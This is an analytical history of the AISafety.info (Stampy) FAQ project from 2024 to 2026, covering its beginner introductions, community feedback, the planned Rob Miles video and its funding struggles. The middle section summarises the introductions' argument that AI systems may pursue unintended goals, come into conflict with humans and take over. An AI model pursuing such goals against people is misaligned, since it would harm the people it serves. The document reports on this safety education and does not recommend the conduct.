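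Limiting a chatbot to a chosen collection of sources can still be useful when the people who run it want to control what its answers are based on. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the UK government was still developing a chatbot of this type in May 2026, and its tests gave clear evidence that the tool saved people time. The restriction does less to make a chatbot reliable when the sources are popular forum posts about alignment, which lack the authority that government pages have on the government's own rules. Stampy has a stronger claim to reliability in the answers its editors have written and reviewed, which are useful with or without a chatbot.

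The collection may also help a general-purpose model find work it would otherwise miss. A LessWrong author used Claude to catalogue the field's literature for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. After a commenter pointed out that work published outside the usual paper archive might be missing, the author found that the catalogue lacked two papers from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the inner workings of language models, and apparently everything from the online journal Distill. Another commenter asked whether the search had found Stampy's dataset, whose sources include the Transformer Circuits Thread.

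## New introductions, a funding shortage and the planned full launch, 2024 to 2026

After the soft launch, the number of answers on the site grew slowly. AISafety.info had 280 in October 2023 and advertised more than 300 articles in a forum post from 2025 or later. The team had hundreds of drafts in 2023, so it evidently left most of them unpublished or merged them into other answers. These totals don't include the work of keeping old articles up to date. The forum post was a copy of one article that needs such updates, a long reading list of other people's introductions to AI safety. The team warned in the post that some entries were over five years old, and that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had little on modern deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

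The project's later posts and funding pages do not make clear whether the third Distillation Fellowship took place. The team had promised an announcement soon, and Lightspeed Grants had offered money for it. In February 2026 Stampy's AI Safety Info still told donors on its donation page that their money would let it continue running fellowships. But much of that page repeats the 2023 plans almost word for word, including the possible hiring of a chief executive, so the team had probably not revised it.

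The redesign that the team had sought a volunteer for got at least as far as a preview, which one of the developers apparently put online. On a page in that preview, *What is this site about?*, the team calls itself a global group of specialists and volunteers.

### Two introductions for busy people

The team's most ambitious new writing was a pair of introductions to AI safety for complete beginners. In a LessWrong post, AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, it asked readers to criticise both. By then it had cross-posted the first four articles of the longer one there. LessWrong's index *AI Alignment Intro Materials* dates those four to 16 April 2025 and the next two to 28 May, so the request probably went up between those dates.

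The shorter introduction is a single narrative article that takes about 16 minutes to read. The team wanted it to give a decent picture of existential risk from AI to someone who would never read anything else on the subject. According to the article, companies are racing to build AI that is smarter than people, and experts think they may succeed within a decade. Engineers grow such a system by training a network on data until it performs well, rather than designing it part by part, and nobody knows how the result works. Experts disagree about whether people will lose control of these systems and whether everyone would die as a result. Some decision-makers now talk about extinction, but humanity has no plan.

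The longer introduction has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, or roughly an hour of reading. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, the opening page of the series, divides the argument into four parts:

1. AI systems far smarter than people may arrive soon. Progress is fast and may bring AI to the human level, which is not an upper limit, and superintelligent AI may follow shortly afterwards.
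2. These systems may end up opposed to us. They may pursue goals of their own, and if those goals differ from ours, the difference may lead to conflict.
3. The consequences could include human extinction, because AI may win that conflict and take over. They could also include great benefits, if people develop AI safely.
4. Experts are worried, but humanity has no real plan, and the reader may be able to help.

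The first three parts build on one another, and nearly all of them contain a "may". Suppose a reader gives each part a 70% chance, assuming that the parts before it are true. The chance of a takeover is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A more sceptical reader who gives each part 30% gets just under 3%. Both might reasonably want somebody to have a plan, so the fourth part does not require the first three to be nearly certain. The second part probably needs the most explaining, because many people can see that AI is improving quickly, but fewer can readily say why a machine would pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

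In 2023 the team worried that readers might learn how powerful AI could become but not why alignment is hard. The order of the series raises the same concern. The first four articles the team copied to LessWrong all come from the part about how capable AI may become. The team also wanted each article to work alone, so that people could link to it without the rest. Someone who follows a link to the article on the short road from human-level to superintelligent AI may be impressed and read no further. The short introduction avoids this problem for anyone who finishes it, because it covers the whole argument in one sitting.

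The introductions are also more opinionated than the FAQ, whose editors try to mention every major position. The team described them as a frank presentation of its own beliefs, and said on the series' opening page that it would make the case that AI poses an existential risk. An introduction that stopped for each dispute would be hard to read, and the team does acknowledge in the short one that experts disagree about the outcome. Still, a newcomer who reads only the introduction sees one side's best argument, and has to follow the links to learn how much of it other researchers would dispute. The fourth part, headed "We need to get our act together", comes close to a call for action, although the site's stated policy is only to avoid advocating any particular measure.

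### A different request to the same forum

In 2023 the team had listed errors of fact and logic first among the feedback it wanted. In 2025 it still wanted to hear about mistakes in the short introduction, but it first asked whether the opening paragraph and the article as a whole were engaging, and whether the article was the right length. It then asked whether the article was hard to read, whether it covered the risks that worried the forum's members, and whether it needed more or fewer links and footnotes.

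This makes sense because the FAQ was meant for everyone, whereas the introductions were for a busy and reasonably smart member of the public. The team hoped that LessWrong's users would be eager to send them to friends, relatives and colleagues. People rarely send a relative an article that is accurate but dull, or one that makes the sender look odd. The team gave "Seems OK, but talking about AI doom to family is weird" as one example of a useful comment.

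The new format also gave the team room for the explanations that a LessWrong reader had found missing from the old "New to AI Safety" section. At 240 words a minute, a 16-minute article runs to about 3,800 words, which is enough to explain what sort of system the writer has in mind and give a few examples.

LessWrong's regulars can only guess what newcomers, the intended readers, would find boring or alarming. The team partly allowed for this by asking anyone who had shared the short article with friends or family what those people had said about it. A second-hand report from a real beginner is better evidence than an expert's guess, although friends may be polite. Testing the drafts directly on the public would have been better still, but the team did not mention doing so.

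The articles copied to the forum attracted little interest. The six in LessWrong's index scored between 10 and 23 points and had three comments in total, whereas the soft launch post had scored 120. The index is meant for people who already accept that AI is dangerous and want to learn more, which is almost the opposite of the audience the team had in mind. Regulars had little reason to vote for an explanation of things they already knew, so the low scores are weak evidence about how the public would respond. The articles also had plenty of competition, since the site's own reading list includes two dozen introductions by other people that take less than about ten minutes to read.

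### What to do with objections

One commenter on the request recommended collapsible sections, which stay hidden under a title until the reader clicks on it. People have so many different objections to the argument about AI risk that an article answering all of them becomes too long to finish, but a reader whose favourite objection is missing will not be persuaded. Collapsing the answers would greatly reduce this problem.

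The team agreed about the difficulty and asked what the commenter would collapse, whether a collapsible section was just an extended footnote, whether a link to another page would do as well, and which website used the technique well. The commenter had no time to review the introductions and so didn't say what to collapse, but replied that readers see a footnote as something they can safely skip. A collapsible section has a visible title, so a sceptic can see that the article deals with an objection without opening it. It also suits longer passages and interrupts the reading less than a link to another page. Links are better for digressions that few readers will want, since many people open every collapsed section they meet. The commenter gave two good examples, a course by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and the essays of Holden Karnofsky.

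Another participant shared an experiment with extreme folding and asked whether it went too far. The first commenter thought some people would love it but that it was too much for a general audience.

In 2023 a reader complained that the site's expanding panels were confusing. Collapsible sections should avoid that problem because they add no questions to the page and close completely. They also offer some of what the EA Forum reader wanted from a questionnaire. The writers would have to choose which objections deserve a title, but the FAQ team is unusually well placed to do that because it has been collecting questions since about 2020.

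### Waiting for the video

The team wanted the criticism quickly because Miles was making a video to accompany the introductions and would link to them. It expected each introduction to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. This was a modest forecast, since the site had 15,000 visitors a month in 2023.

The plan closely resembled the full launch promised in October 2023. The project's posts and funding pages don't make clear whether that launch happened. In its 2025 request, the team presented the influx of viewers as an upcoming opportunity. In its later fundraiser, *Keep Stampy Alive*, AISafety.info listed "finishing a video with Rob Miles" among its commitments. This was probably the same video, in which case it was still unfinished at the time of the appeal. The team does not appear to have published a count of visitors from any of his videos.

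Miles had released one major video in the meantime, *AI Ruined My Year*, which was out by early June 2024. It covers events in AI since his previous video about a year before, and the soul-searching they caused him. In *The urgent need for AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thought it might be an even better first introduction than a clear, nontechnical talk by the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A video that attracts beginners would have been a natural occasion for the launch, but Häggström's recommendation doesn't show whether the video sent any of them to the FAQ.

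In August 2025 Miles told Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that technical questions still interested him most, but that what people do about AI now mattered more. He was planning videos that each take a claim he keeps hearing and explain why it is wrong. The FAQ suits such videos because each could link to its answer to the same objection. But Miles edits his videos carefully, and had left a gap of about a year before *AI Ruined My Year*. The FAQ project had a few months' funding and could not easily plan around his schedule, and it had no other publicity on the scale of his videos.

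### Money for a few months at a time

No funding on record for 2024 or 2025 matches the roughly $100,000 that paid for the first fellowships. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round lists a $60,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn for general support of AI Safety Info.

That figure overstates the evaluators' support. In this fund's process, each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do for each applicant at different levels of funding, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists recommendations for the FAQ of $20,000 from the main group of evaluators, $4,000 from a group concerned with freedom, and nothing from a group concerned with fairness. A simulated evaluator, which averaged everyone's estimates, added $23,000. The total was $47,000, but the project kept the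 $60,000 it had already been awarded as a Speculation Grant, an advance that an applicant can get before the evaluators finish. The round distributed $19.86 million, so the FAQ's share was about 0.3%.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list the project as a recipient, although that round was much larger, with $34.33 million in recommendations. The project may have applied and been rejected, or it may not have applied. Alignment Ecosystem Development, the group behind EigenKarma, received $91,000, but it has many other projects. According to Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024*, an earlier grant of $99,330 to the group paid for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time workers for a year. The group counted AISafety.info among about 15 projects that it had built, owned, maintained or worked on with partners, so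 the FAQ can have received only a little of those workers' time.

Other organisations that introduce people to AI safety also had trouble raising money. Gavin Leech, who distributes money through Manifund, grouped the FAQ with BlueDot, Non-Trivial and AI Safety Camp in a June 2025 comment included in the site's *Where regrantors give*. He wrote that three of the four struggled to get money from institutions, but did not name the three.

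By February 2026 the team had appealed to the public in *Keep Stampy Alive*, which said that "Stampy is about to die". AISafety.info usually spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. At the 2023 fellows' rate of $2,500, that would pay two people and leave $1,000 for everything else. The team promised to finish the chatbot and the Miles video in any case. With more money it would also write articles, make short videos, translate the best articles on AI safety, run outreach summits, and turn the chatbot into an assistant that helps people reason well.

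The goal was $40,000, which the team said would last three to four months. That estimate is correct at the usual rate of spending, but at the reduced rate the money would last more than six months. The team was therefore asking for enough to return briefly to full strength and test its new ideas, rather than to keep the existing site running for as long as possible. This was a hard case to make to small donors, who might care more about preserving 300 articles than about trying summits and short videos.

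The appeal had raised $375 from five supporters by February and $395 by May, which was about 1% of the goal and enough to cover one day at the usual rate. One donor to the project itself, Richard Schwall, praised Miles's videos and added that Stampy looked promising too. He is presumably the Rick Schwall whose charity had funded the first fellowship.

Larger donors then supported the project. By November 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list had two entries for AISafety Info in the 2026 round, with no explanation of why there were two. The recommended grants total $162,000, half from Tallinn and half from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. If both donors pay in full, the money would cover more than 13 months at the usual rate.

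Tallinn's share comes with a matching pledge of another $26,000, which the project gets only if it raises money elsewhere. The fund introduced these pledges in 2025, partly to make organisations less dependent on it, and has matched outside donations at rates such as half, equal or triple. The list does not include the rate for AISafety.info. At an equal rate, the team would have to raise $26,000 from other donors, about 66 times what its public appeal had raised by May. The recommendations could let the team rebuild its staff, but it is not clear whether it has hired anyone yet or how many people now work on the site.
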